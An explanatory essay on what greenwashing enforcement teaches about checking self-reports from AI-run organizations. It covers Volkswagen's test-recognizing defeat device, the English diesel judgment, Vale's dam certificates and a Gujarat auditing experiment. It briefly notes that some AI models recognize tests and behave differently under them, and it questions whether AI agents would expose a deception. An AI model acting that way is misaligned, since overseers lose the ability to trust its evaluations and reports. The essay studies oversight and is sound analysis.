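# What greenwashing enforcement teaches about checking the self-reports of AI-run organizations

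## Greenwashing, self-reports and organizations that optimize

Greenwashing means using false, vague or selective claims to make an organization, product or fund look better for the environment than it is. Cases range from outright lies to a flattering adjective on a label. Regulators, auditors, courts and scientists have spent decades trying to separate false claims from true ones, with mixed success. Their record is useful to anyone who has to judge an organization by its self-reports, environmental or not.

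That account is a self-report, which is an organization's own statement about its conduct or results, made to a regulator, investors, customers or the public. Other examples are a chemical plant's table of what it put into the river last month and the "Greenlist" mark on Windex, a window cleaner. The mark was the maker's own trademark, and a guide for managers from the business school IESE recounts that critics in 2009 accused the company of misleading shoppers with it.

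Companies report to investors on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters. *Allbirds' 600% stock surge says a lot* (Dhanorkar, 2026) says that every company measured these differently in the early 2000s, which made comparison impossible and greenwashing easy. Standard-setting bodies later agreed on common metrics. Private agencies now score companies on them, but these ESG ratings rest largely on what the companies themselves disclose. A lot of money is invested based on the ratings, and *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki, 2026) puts ESG-related investments at more than $30 trillion.

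### Why regulators rely on self-reports

Often only the people who run a factory know what went down its drain last night. To find out, an outsider has to bring instruments to the site or leave them there, and both cost money. Most environmental programs therefore ask factories to report their own discharges.

In the US wastewater program, inspections seem unlikely to replace facilities' own measurements. Roughly 335,000 facilities held discharge permits in fiscal 2020, according to *Clean Water Act* (2021), a study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. About 60,000 of them had to measure their own pollutants and send in the results. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the federal regulator, made 8,300 inspections in fiscal 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *EPA Touts Environmental Enforcement It Says Surpasses Biden*. If inspectors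 had visited only wastewater permit holders, they would have reached about one in forty. Actual coverage is better than this comparison suggests, because 47 states run all or part of the program and inspect facilities themselves. EPA's larger total for the year, over 14,000 "compliance monitoring activities", includes reviews of records and requests for information.

GAO's *Environmental Enforcement* (1993) had described the weakness a generation earlier. Facilities identified themselves as subject to regulation and did their own monitoring and reporting, and neither EPA nor many states could be certain that the results were "representative and free of error or falsification". The later study found that the data were still poor. Two of the 17 states EPA had recently assessed met its expectations for accurate and complete records. For about 30 percent of facilities, the national database was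 too incomplete for EPA to track compliance.

Self-reports still have some value. Some organizations report their own violations, at least when the regulator gives them an incentive to. In fiscal 2025, EPA processed 538 voluntary disclosures and audit agreements with new owners, which covered violations at 957 facilities.

### Why a rewarded report drifts from the conduct

Suppose a plant must bring its pollution below a limit, and its reward (a permit, a bonus, a better rating) depends on the figure it reports. It can cut its pollution at some cost *c*, or it can falsify the report, which costs almost nothing unless somebody finds out. If *p* is the chance of discovery and *L* is the resulting loss, the false report has an expected cost of about *pL*, and an organization that counts only money will prefer it whenever *pL* is less than *c*.

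In a hypothetical case, a filter costs $2 million a year, and exposure of a false report would cost $50 million. If one false report in a hundred is exposed, the expected penalty is $500,000, so lying is $1.5 million cheaper than running the filter. The filter is cheaper only if the chance of exposure is above 4 percent. The incentive to lie therefore depends heavily on the detection rate, which is the share of all false reports that somebody finds, counting those never exposed in the total.

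That rate has probably been low for environmental advertising in the United States. In *The Drivers of Greenwashing*, Delmas and Burbano (2011) reviewed cases brought by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising. They found 37 environmental cases in the decade from 1990, then none until 2009, when there were five. They concluded that firms likely see punishment as improbable. According to an article from Columbia Business School, larger and more profitable firms can also absorb a penalty more easily. Dhanorkar applies the same reasoning to "AI washing", in which companies oversell their use of AI. Shares in the shoe company Allbirds rose 600 percent after it announced a vague plan to pivot to AI, and the expected penalty is small compared with gains of that size.

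The drift can happen without anyone making this calculation. The causes Delmas and Burbano list include pay and promotion schemes, poor communication between departments, and managers' ordinary optimism. A marketing team may not know what the engineers know. A manager whose bonus depends on a reading may take the sample on a good day and believe it is typical.

### Talk against conduct

Delmas and Burbano define greenwashing as poor environmental performance combined with positive communication about it. They sort firms on a grid by performance and communication, and call poor performers "brown."

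| | Poor environmental performance | Good environmental performance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Positive communication** | Greenwashing firm | Vocal green firm |
| **No communication** | Silent brown firm | Silent green firm |

A firm can start greenwashing in two ways. A vocal green firm can let its conduct slip while it keeps advertising, or a silent brown firm can start to make green claims. The second is quicker, since a company can rewrite its website much faster than it can rebuild a plant. Some firms with good environmental conduct say little about it, which Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki call "greenhushing", so a thin report is poor evidence of bad conduct.

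Detection gets difficult in the top row. A greenwashing firm and a vocal green firm may publish much the same report, so a reader who has only the report cannot tell which kind of firm wrote it. Some evidence about the firm's conduct has to come from another source.

One possible source of evidence is spending that a firm would be unlikely to make just for show. Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki measured the gap between climate talk and conduct at 200 large European companies in fiscal 2023, using a common climate disclosure score for talk and emissions relative to company size for conduct. The gap was narrower at companies that used more renewable energy or invested more in environmental equipment. It was wider at members of flagship stock indexes, which face strong pressure to look good. Outside validation of a firm's climate targets did not help explain the gap. When the researchers replaced the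 disclosure score with another agency's rating, the index effect disappeared but the renewable-energy effect remained, so the renewable-energy result is more reliable. Because the data cover only one year, they can't show that the spending made companies more honest.

### Four kinds of false report

The greenwashing corner holds very different things, and a check that exposes one can miss another. Four kinds will recur:

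- A fabricated figure: a plant enters a lead reading for a day on which nobody took a sample.
- A result true only under test: Volkswagen's diesel cars met the emissions limits in the laboratory and exceeded them on the road.
- A selective truth: General Electric advertised its environmental work while it lobbied against new clean-air requirements, an example from Delmas and Burbano.
- A claim too vague to check: a label reads "eco-friendly".

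An auditor who asks for the laboratory slip behind the lead reading will discover that none exists. Rerunning the official test on the Volkswagen wouldn't reveal a problem, because the car would pass every time. A fact-checker could confirm every sentence of the General Electric campaign without learning about the lobbying. The claim "eco-friendly" can't be checked until someone defines it.

Real cases can be hard to classify. Delmas and Burbano report that ten LG refrigerator models carried the government-backed Energy Star label although their printed energy figures were wrong and the models missed the standard. We can't tell from a wrong figure alone whether somebody invented it, measured it under flattering conditions or made an honest mistake. Counts of greenwashing need similar care. The consultancy TerraChoice found at least one of its "seven sins" in more than 95 percent of the products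 it surveyed in 2008 and 2009, but the sins include vagueness and missing proof as well as outright falsehood, so the figure is not an estimate of how often companies lie.

Only some of this is legally fraud. US federal law bans deceptive advertising of products and services, but Delmas and Burbano note that criminal liability under the FTC Act requires an intent to defraud or mislead, and that federal regulation doesn't cover the rest of a firm's greenwashing. A deliberately invented figure is the clearest case of fraud. Rigging a test can be just as serious. Dhanorkar reports that fines, settlements and criminal charges cost Volkswagen over $30 billion. Selective truths are harder to penalize because each sentence may be accurate.

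Vague claims are awkward for the regulator too. In 2009 the FTC charged Kmart over disposable plates that the retailer sold as biodegradable. The plates might well have rotted in a compost heap, but Americans mostly send such plates to landfills, incinerators or recycling facilities, where they would not break down in a reasonable time. The FTC conceded that even a fruit or vegetable might fail this standard.

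### Organizations that optimize, and organizations that AI runs

The plant in the filter example is an optimizing organization, one that chooses its actions by how well they score on a target, such as profit, a rating or a test result. Real firms fit this description only in part. Habit, pride, fear of scandal and the consciences of their people also affect what they do, and comparing *pL* with *c* leaves these out. Because the definition doesn't depend on what the organization is made of, it could fit a collection of computer programs at least as well as a company of people.

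AI agents are AI models that carry out tasks over many steps by using software tools. Here, an AI-run organization is one in which AI agents make most operating decisions and write most reports, with few people checking them. The AI would write the organization's self-report and also carry out much of the conduct it covers, which differs from AI washing, where people exaggerate what their AI can do.

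The most detailed public figures on how close anyone is to an AI-run organization concern Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. In September 2026, it estimated that Claude had "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story, reports that the share had been 1 percent in March and that people and AI worked together on more than 90 percent of the research. About 30,000 agents were working at once on the company's main internal platform. Claude did not operate fully autonomously in any part of the work Anthropic measured.

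Anthropic is well short of the definition, because the estimate covers only research and development, and people supervise that work. The change was notably fast, from 1 percent to 26 percent in about five months.

The 26 percent is also a self-report, and Anthropic produced it using ratings from its own models. The company gives the usual reason for publishing such numbers, which is that the organization has information outsiders lack. It wants to "minimize the gap between what frontier labs know and what the public knows" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to let evaluators from several outside organizations work inside the company and monitor these metrics.

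METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its best estimate was that models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). This estimate measures pace and does not confirm how much of the work Claude leads. Readers also cannot check how METR reached it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes public knowledge of the subject across the industry as almost entirely dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

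### What might not carry over

Every method that has exposed a false report depended on particular conditions. Outsiders could put instruments in a Volkswagen and drive it on an ordinary road. The German fund manager DWS had an employee who knew how its ESG claims compared with its practice and was willing to report the difference. Both firms were run by people, and the same conditions may not hold when an AI writes the report.

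The first of two main reasons for doubt is that firms contain people with interests of their own. An engineer may fear prison more than the loss of a bonus. An accountant passed over for promotion may keep copies of incriminating emails, and a junior employee may find the deception shameful. A large deception usually requires many such people to stay silent, and regulators have learned to offer them money, protection or leniency in return for talking. It is unclear whether any of the thousands of agents running on the same model would report a deception, or what a regulator could offer them to do so.

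The second concerns the evidence about human firms, which comes mostly from cases that somebody caught. Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki argue that greenwashing research that starts from lawsuits and scandals overlooks the sophisticated cases that stay legal and unnoticed. If insiders exposed eight of ten known frauds, they would seem very good at detecting fraud. But if there were 100 frauds in all, insiders exposed only 8 percent of them, and if there were 1,000, less than 1 percent. Researchers can't tell from the ten known cases how many frauds there were, or whether the hidden ones resembled the exposed ones or stayed hidden because they were better made.

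## How Volkswagen's cars recognized the emissions test

Volkswagen's diesel cars met emissions limits in the laboratory but not on the road. Software in the engine computer inferred from the pattern of driving when a test was under way, and it ran the emissions controls at full strength only during the test. Such a mechanism is called a defeat device. It depends on test recognition, which means detecting a test and behaving differently because of it. Some AI models do this too, and some factories time their pollution around monitoring days, but engineers and judges have had a decade to examine the car version in detail.

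### What the software switched

Lady Justice Cockerill (2026), an English judge, gave one of the fullest public accounts of the engineering in *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others*, a later case against other carmakers.

A diesel engine ignites its fuel in hot, compressed air, and at those temperatures nitrogen and oxygen combine into nitrogen oxides (NOx), which harm health. Carmakers had three main ways to limit NOx. Exhaust gas recirculation feeds some of the exhaust back into the engine, where it dilutes the oxygen and lowers the temperature. A NOx trap stores the gas on a catalyst until a burst of extra fuel clears it. Selective catalytic reduction injects a urea solution, sold as AdBlue, into the exhaust, where a catalyst turns the NOx into nitrogen and water.

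All three controls have drawbacks. Recirculation makes the engine less efficient and produces more soot. The trap uses fuel, and the AdBlue tank needs refilling, which manufacturers didn't want drivers to have to do between services. These drawbacks are the *c* of the filter example, the burden of real compliance, and they last as long as the controls run. An engine that controlled NOx fully only during the test would avoid nearly all of them.

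Europe's official test at the time, the New European Driving Cycle, was easy to recognize because it followed a fixed routine unlike ordinary journeys. Technicians left the car for at least six hours in a room at 20 to 30°C and then drove it on rollers for 1,180 seconds. The driver followed a line on a monitor that set the speed for each second, repeating the same 195-second city pattern four times before a faster stretch that briefly reached 120 km/h.

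Volkswagen's EA189 engine took advantage of that in a few steps:

1. The car could begin a journey in test mode, with a high rate of exhaust recirculation.
2. The software compared acceleration and other readings with the path that the official test would follow.
3. When the readings departed from that path, typically after a few seconds on a real road, the computer switched to road mode, which had its own settings and less recirculation.
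4. On the rollers the readings never departed from the path, so the car stayed in test mode to the end.

In road mode the car would have failed the test. Cockerill also mentions a cruder device that another manufacturer reportedly used. It cut exhaust gas recirculation 22 minutes after the start, when a 20-minute test would be over.

### Why the official test kept passing the cars

Approval could involve up to three runs of the test, and later checks on cars already in use followed the same cycle, so the repeats added no protection. Regulators were also unlikely to find the switch in manufacturers' documents, because until May 2016 European rules for cars did not require manufacturers to describe when and how their software changed the emissions controls.

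Europe had banned such software, and had a fair idea of how to detect it, years before anyone caught Volkswagen using it. According to Lange, the member of the European Parliament who proposed the ban in 1997, six truck makers had used such software in the United States in the early 1990s, and carmakers' electronics were known to be capable of the same thing. The EU adopted the ban in 1998. Its 2007 emissions regulation directed the European Commission to consider portable instruments that could measure exhaust on the road.

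The test's predictability was a bigger weakness than its use of rollers. After the scandal broke, Germany's motor transport authority put cars from a range of manufacturers through altered versions of the official cycle, for example with the engine already hot. Cars from every manufacturer it tested exceeded the limits. These small changes were enough to reveal a gap between the official results and emissions under other conditions, but they couldn't show what caused it.

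### Three cars on the road in California

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to find out how European diesel cars sold in the United States performed in ordinary driving. One of the engineers, Thiruvengadam (2019), later recalled in slides that the team proposed a budget of about $194,000, received about $69,000, and owed a good deal to "serendipity".

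*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports tests of three cars. The researchers fitted each car with a portable exhaust analyzer and drove it over five routes through cities, along highways and up and down hills. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 km, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. Two of the cars went through the standard test at the laboratory of the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's regulator.

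| Car | Main NOx control | NOx on the road, against the US standard | NOx in CARB's laboratory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | NOx trap | 15 to 35 times | Below the standard |
| B | AdBlue-type system | 5 to 20 times | Below the standard |
| C | AdBlue-type system | At or below, but about 10 times on hills | Not tested |

Several innocent explanations do not account for these figures. Broken equipment was not the cause, because cars A and B emitted roughly half the permitted amount or less in the laboratory, and a scan had found no fault codes. Cold engines were not the cause either, because every road test began with the engine warm. When car A burned the soot out of its particle filter, its NOx rose by 19 to 90 percent, far too little to explain a factor of 15. Difficult roads explain at most part of the excess, because car C mostly met the standard on the same routes. Car B also met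 it on flat stretches of highway in cruise control.

In their summary, the engineers named no manufacturer, accused nobody of cheating, and limited their conclusions to the three cars. The university did not identify the two high emitters as Volkswagens until September 2015, in WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles*.

EPA and CARB uncovered the software after the study raised questions about the cars, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. On September 18, 2015, EPA issued a formal notice of violation covering four-cylinder Volkswagen and Audi diesels from model years 2009 to 2015 (CARB, *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*). The software had therefore escaped official notice for several years. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts NOx emissions in normal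 driving at up to 40 times the standard. That year Volkswagen admitted that it had installed cheating software in 11 million diesel vehicles, according to *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak*, a Norwegian news report in Teknisk Ukeblad.

Volkswagen still disputed in an English court that the software was legally a defeat device. It argued that the court should compare the car's emissions on the road with and without the software, which would make the test result irrelevant. It also argued that a rise in NOx should be weighed against any fall in other pollutants. In 2020 Mr Justice Waksman rejected both arguments and compared the car in the test with the car on the road, one pollutant at a time.

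The trade-off Volkswagen appealed to was real but lopsided. A French expert examined what seems to have been the same type of car and estimated that running recirculation on the road as it ran in the test would have cut NOx by around 50 percent, especially in city traffic. Carbon monoxide, unburned fuel and carbon dioxide would probably have risen by around 5 percent.

### On-road testing in Europe

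European officials were already working on a road test before the scandal. ICCT (2014) combined the American measurements with European ones, covering 15 diesel cars and 97 trips. Nearly all the European data came from members of the working group preparing the new rules.

The Real Driving Emissions test took effect in stages. Monitoring began in April 2016 for newly approved types of car, and from September 2017 manufacturers had to run the test and make the results available. Numerical limits followed gradually as "conformity factors", which set how far a car's road emissions may exceed the laboratory limit and have tightened over time.

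A portable instrument measures the exhaust during a trip of 90 to 120 minutes in real traffic, split about equally between city, rural and motorway driving. The rules set these proportions and some bounds on speed, but they don't prescribe a speed for each second, so the car's software has no known sequence of speeds to compare with its readings. A designer might still program it to look for other signs of a test, such as a long mixed trip after a night's parking, but each sign would also occur in ordinary driving and switch on the emission controls then too.

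Manufacturers must now also describe their emissions strategies, and since July 2017 they have had to declare that a car contains no prohibited defeat device. This declaration is another self-report, but it could deter a manufacturer that expects someone to check it.

The effect is easiest to see in the carmakers' software. Cockerill found that all the lead manufacturers in her case had issued updates that substantially widened the conditions in which recirculation ran at higher rates. According to a table from the car owners' lawyers, two Peugeot-Citroën models originally began to cut recirculation when the air fell below about 17 to 19°C. One update lowered that threshold to about 7 to 9°C, and another to around freezing. Government road tests, talks between German officials and the industry, and public anger came before or alongside these updates, so the updates can't be attributed to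 the new test alone. The changes in settings also don't show how much NOx on-road testing has prevented.

### The English judgment of July 2026

On July 10, 2026, Cockerill ruled on claims by about 1.6 million owners of diesel cars. She tried the legal questions on 20 sample cars made by Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan. Nobody alleged that any of the sample cars contained Volkswagen's switch. The owners complained of roughly 40 other devices and said that only about seven recognized the test.

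Many of the others were "thermal windows". A car with a thermal window uses full exhaust recirculation only within a range of temperatures, which usually includes those of the official test, and recirculates less outside it. Some reduction is unavoidable, because an engine that recirculates too much exhaust in very cold air may not burn its fuel steadily. The dispute was over how early and how sharply a manufacturer may reduce recirculation.

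EU law defines a defeat device as an element of design that senses temperature, speed or another parameter "for the purpose of" adjusting the emissions controls, and makes them less effective in normal use. A manufacturer can justify one on narrow grounds, such as protecting the engine from damage and keeping the car safe to drive. Both sides accepted that the numerical NOx limits applied to these cars only in the laboratory test, so the owners could not win just by showing that a car exceeded the limit on the road, even by a large amount.

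They argued instead that the controls must work in normal driving roughly as they do in the test, at any temperature from −15 to 40°C. The regulation was meant to make outdoor air cleaner, and a control that weakens outside the laboratory defeats that aim. Cockerill objected that this reading would outlaw almost every diesel car of the period and would prohibit even a device that briefly reduced exhaust recirculation by a fraction of a percentage point at −10°C.

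Some manufacturers replied that the law bans only true cheating devices. Others wanted the court to consider all pollutants together and let engineers decide how to balance them. Cockerill had some reservations about this side too, and said some manufacturers came close to claiming "carte blanche" for any car that passed the test.

Cockerill defined a defeat device narrowly. It must sense some feature of the test, or of its boundary, and must "objectively" operate with the purpose of making the controls work better when it does so. The High Court's official summary, *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), adds that there must be an intention to make the system behave differently under test. Cockerill called this an "intentional and/or impermissible purpose", as quoted in Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026). The word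 "objectively" suggests that a court may infer the purpose from how a device works, even if no engineer admits to it.

Most of the allegations failed on that definition. Ford, Renault and Nissan defeated every allegation against them, according to the law firm Clifford Chance's *"Dieselgate" Group Litigation* (2026). The court found prohibited devices in three of the 20 sample cars, one Mercedes and two older Peugeot-Citroën cars.

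The two devices that failed resemble Volkswagen's. The Mercedes device kept the engine coolant artificially cool, which reduced NOx. The owners said it worked only in mild air and from a cool start, for about as long as the test would take. Mercedes had removed it with an update in December 2015. The Peugeot-Citroën device changed how the engine injected fuel. The owners said it came on when seven readings together matched the fast part of the test, and a timer limited it to two minutes or less per drive. It is hard to think of an engineering reason for that time limit.

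### Why European courts went further

The EU's Court of Justice had reached a broader rule in two steps. In December 2020, it held in *CLCV* that a device that detects the approval test in order to improve the result is a defeat device, even if the improvement occasionally occurs on the road too. English courts must follow this ruling because it came before the end of the Brexit transition. Cockerill followed it but pointed out that the device in *CLCV* recognized the test, so the ruling left open how to treat devices that don't.

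In 2022, the EU court ruled in *GSMB Invest* on a Volkswagen that ran its emissions controls fully only between 15 and 33°C and below 1,000 meters. The court found that this restriction was a defeat device because Europeans often drive in colder air and on higher ground, so the controls were weaker in normal use. A later ruling applied the same rule to a cut in exhaust recirculation of only 15 percent. A German court applying these precedents said expressly that the words "for the purpose of" don't make the test depend on the manufacturer's intent.

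Cockerill was free to depart from EU court rulings made after 2020, and she gave several reasons for not following *GSMB Invest*. The national court that referred the case had wrongly told the EU judges that diesels must pass a cold-start test at −7°C. The parties in that case had conceded that temperatures below 15°C were normal, but the carmakers in London contested this with expert evidence. The EU court had also reasoned as though the emissions limits applied outside the test. The owners' lawyers warned that her approach would turn Great Britain into a "defeat device Brexit Island".

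The EU ruling is wrong about the cold-start test, but that doesn't show which rule is better, because a court could correct the error and still hold that a car should control its NOx on a chilly morning.

On October 8, 2026, Cockerill refused the owners permission to appeal, so they must now ask the Court of Appeal directly, according to Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026). Leigh Day's *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment* (2026) says their lawyers intend to do so. The owners did win one important point, that individuals can sue for damages if their car contains a prohibited device. Mercedes has told a London court that it owes such buyers nothing because they suffered no loss, according to Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing*.

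### Measuring a gap and proving a purpose

The West Virginia engineers measured emissions at 15 to 35 times the standard for about $69,000, without needing to read Volkswagen's code or emails. In London, the experts' reports ran to over 10,000 pages. One of those experts, Daniel Carder of the West Virginia team, gave evidence against Ford for the owners, who lost.

Much of the extra effort went into tying a gap to a particular piece of software. Engineers restored the sample cars' original programs, then tested the cars on rollers and roads while recording what the engine computers were doing. Results from identical tests of the same car could differ by 10 percent in either direction. That variation hardly matters when a car emits 15 times the standard, but it can hide the effect of one setting among thousands. No test isolated the effect of some devices, and a few never came on during testing.

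The definition of a defeat device also required a purpose, which excluded much that an instrument would have detected. According to the court's summary, a broader definition would have covered more devices, including some in every lead manufacturer's cars. But the purpose requirement explains only some of the carmakers' victories. Most of the allegations would have failed even under the broader definition, often because the device worked only outside normal driving conditions or because the owners hadn't proved that it made the controls less effective.

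There is a good argument for requiring purpose, because engines need different settings in different conditions and a rule that treated every difference as cheating would punish sound engineering. But an optimizing organization can produce a large gap between test and road results without recognizing the test. If a manufacturer tunes its engine for the test conditions and saves money everywhere else, the result on the road may be much the same as Volkswagen's. Cockerill accepted that engineers in practice start from the test conditions and "radiate outwards".

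On-road limits avoid this problem because the regulator doesn't have to ask what a car's designers intended. The car fails if it emits too much during a road test. The cars sampled in London dated from around 2012 to 2017, so most were too old for those limits to apply.

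## Dam certificates at Vale and an audit experiment in Gujarat

A regulator that can't measure everything itself often makes companies hire a third-party auditor, an outside firm or person who checks a self-report and states whether it is accurate. These auditors check financial accounts, food safety, timber and carbon offsets (credits for emission cuts made elsewhere), and evaluators such as METR do related work at AI companies. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) points out a conflict of interest common to many of these markets. The company under audit chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports too many problems can lose the client.

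Volkswagen had to write software to get its cars through the official test, but a company that hires its own checker may only have to pick a lenient one.

### What the SEC alleged about Vale

Vale, a Brazilian company, is one of the world's largest producers of iron ore. It stored waste from a mine near the town of Brumadinho behind a dam that collapsed on January 25, 2019. The mud killed 270 people. Some counts give 272 because they include two unborn babies, according to *Brumadinho dam collapse claim progresses following three days hearing in Munich* (2026) by Pogust Goodhead, the claimants' law firm. Four months before the collapse, a Brazilian subsidiary of the German certification company TÜV SÜD certified the dam as stable, according to ECCHR's *Criminal trial opens in Brazil against Vale and TÜV Süd employees* (2026).

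Vale's securities traded in New York, so the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could act over what the company had told investors. The SEC (2022) charged that Vale had manipulated several dam safety audits since 2016, and had known for years that the dam fell short of international safety standards. The complaint, as quoted in a record of the case at NYU, alleges that Vale:

- obtained stability declarations with laboratory data it knew to be unreliable;
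- concealed important information from its dam safety auditors;
- disregarded best practice and minimum safety standards;
- removed auditors and firms that threatened its ability to obtain the declarations;
- made false and misleading statements to investors.

To calculate whether a dam will hold, an auditor needs good data on the material in it. If the data were bad and Vale held back other facts, even an honest auditor could have signed a certificate. According to the SEC, an auditor who threatened to refuse could lose the work. Vale then needed to find only one firm that would sign.

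Vale assured investors in its public reports that it followed the "strictest international practices" and that 100 percent of its dams were certified stable. If every dam had a signed certificate, the claim about certification was literally true. Comparing it with the certificates would not have revealed the alleged fraud, which was in how Vale had obtained them.

The SEC filed its case more than three years after the collapse had shown that the dam was unstable. Vale agreed to pay $55.9 million, including a $25 million penalty and $30.9 million in surrendered gains and interest, according to the SEC's *Brazilian Mining Company to Pay $55.9 Million to Settle Charges* (2023). The court entered final judgment in April 2023. Vale neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and the court made no findings of fact.

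The payment is small compared with the more than $1 billion that the SEC says Vale raised in US debt markets while concealing the risk. Vale also lost more than $4 billion in market value, but only after the dam collapsed. If the dam had held, the certificates might never have cost the company anything.

### The certifier in court

More than 1,500 claimants are suing TÜV SÜD in Munich for over €600 million, according to Antenne Bayern's *Münchner Prozess um Dammbruch mit 270 Toten geht weiter*. They argue that a refusal to certify the dam would have led to evacuations and kept people out of the mine.

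In 2021 TÜV SÜD said it was convinced that it had no legal responsibility for the collapse, and that it believed its Brazilian division and Vale had complied with local laws and standards, according to Insurance Journal's *TÜV SÜD Hit by ‘Significant Damages’ Claim in Germany* (2021). This defense resembles the carmakers' argument that their cars met the limits in the legally required test, but a dam can be unsafe even if its certificate meets the rules.

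The Munich judges are applying Brazilian law. They now have to decide whether the German parent company is responsible for events in Brazil, according to *Schadenersatzprozess gegen TÜV-Süd wegen Staudammbruch geht weiter*, a report by the German Catholic news agency KNA. The court scheduled hearings for December 2, 3 and 10, 2026, with two Brazilian engineers and one German engineer as witnesses. It mainly wants to know what data the German engineer had and whether they were enough to judge the dam's stability. The technical reports it had commissioned had not arrived by late November.

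In Brazil, the trial of 16 Vale and TÜV SÜD employees opened on February 23, 2026, on charges that include 272 counts of homicide. Munich prosecutors have investigated a German TÜV SÜD manager since 2019 on suspicion of negligent homicide, but had brought no charges by December 1, according to ECCHR's *Brumadinho-Dammbruch*. ECCHR, a human rights organization that backed the criminal complaint, warns that the time limit for prosecution expires in January 2029. The prosecutors expect to finish investigating by the end of 2026 or early 2027, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany re role in Brumadinho dam collapse*.

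The Resource Centre also describes an allegation that the certifiers switched to new and faulty calculation methods that let them declare the dam stable, instead of refusing to certify it. This kind of misconduct is hard to catch in advance, because stability is calculated and competent engineers may disagree about the method. Smoke from a factory chimney is easier to audit, because a second person can measure it again the next week.

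### Auditor shopping in Gujarat

Researchers did that in Gujarat, a heavily industrial Indian state with three of the country's five most polluted rivers. Its regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, oversees about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the Gujarat High Court decided that inspections were failing and introduced India's first system of third-party environmental audits. Plants that could pollute heavily had to hire an auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution and sent a yearly report to the plant and the board.

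On paper the rules were strict. Each audit team needed four members with relevant degrees, and the board had to recertify the team every two years. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row. The board could strike off an auditor who filed inaccurate reports. If a plant filed no report, the board could close it or cut off its water and electricity.

Regulators, auditors and plant managers all told Duflo and colleagues that the audits were unreliable. The board considered the audit reports useless for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review. Industry had gone to court to have the audit requirement abolished, arguing that the board didn't follow up on the reports.

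Audit prices were also suspiciously low. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost an estimated 40,000 rupees, or about $800 at the time. Plants that reported what they paid had spent about 24,000 rupees on average, and people in the trade said a report could cost as little as 10,000. Auditors could hardly have taken all the required samples for that money, so they presumably made up some of the readings.

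Auditor shopping means choosing an auditor because they are likely to write a favorable report. It makes a reputation for leniency valuable and favors auditors who skip the measurements, because they can charge less than those who do the work. Gujarat's three-year limit on keeping the same auditor could not stop this, since the plant also chose the replacement.

Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform in any country that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. When the US Congress tightened the rules for company auditors in 2002, three former SEC chairmen recommended forcing companies to change auditors regularly, but the proposal failed.

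### How the experiment worked

Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to test a different arrangement. They took the 473 plants subject to private audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. A random draw put 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

1. **Random assignment.** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
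2. **Flat pay from a central pool.** A fund raised for the study paid 45,000 rupees per audit, whatever the auditor reported. This covered the average cost of a real audit and left a small profit.
3. **Backchecks.** A backcheck is an unannounced repeat of an auditor's measurement by someone else, made to test the auditor. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
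4. **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the backchecks.

The colleges were a sensible choice for the backchecks. Under Gujarat's rules they could audit only a more polluting class of plant, so none of the plants in the study could become their clients.

To score accuracy, the researchers took the difference between the auditor's reading and the backcheck for each pollutant. They divided it by the standard deviation of the backcheck readings, which measures how widely those readings vary, so that pollutants in different units could be combined. They then averaged the scores for water pollutants and for air pollutants separately:

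Δ(all) = [Δ(water) + Δ(air)] / 2

A score of zero means the auditor's readings matched the backchecks on average. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed at 45,000 rupees.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced backchecks at a sample of the plants that hired their own auditors. The researchers had not told the auditors that backchecks might happen, and did not use the results to set pay or pass them to the board. These backchecks let the researchers compare auditors' figures with independent ones under both sets of rules.

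### Readings just under the limit

The problem was clearest for soot and dust from boiler chimneys, which the law limited to 150 milligrams per cubic meter. Auditors hired by the plants reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit, but the backchecks found that 59 percent exceeded it.

The false readings also showed a recognizable pattern called bunching, in which improbably many results fall just inside a limit. The table gives the share of soot and dust readings between 75 and 100 percent of the limit.

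| Who hired the auditor | Auditors' readings | Backchecks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The plant | 73% | 19% |
| The researchers, under the new rules | 39% | 14% |

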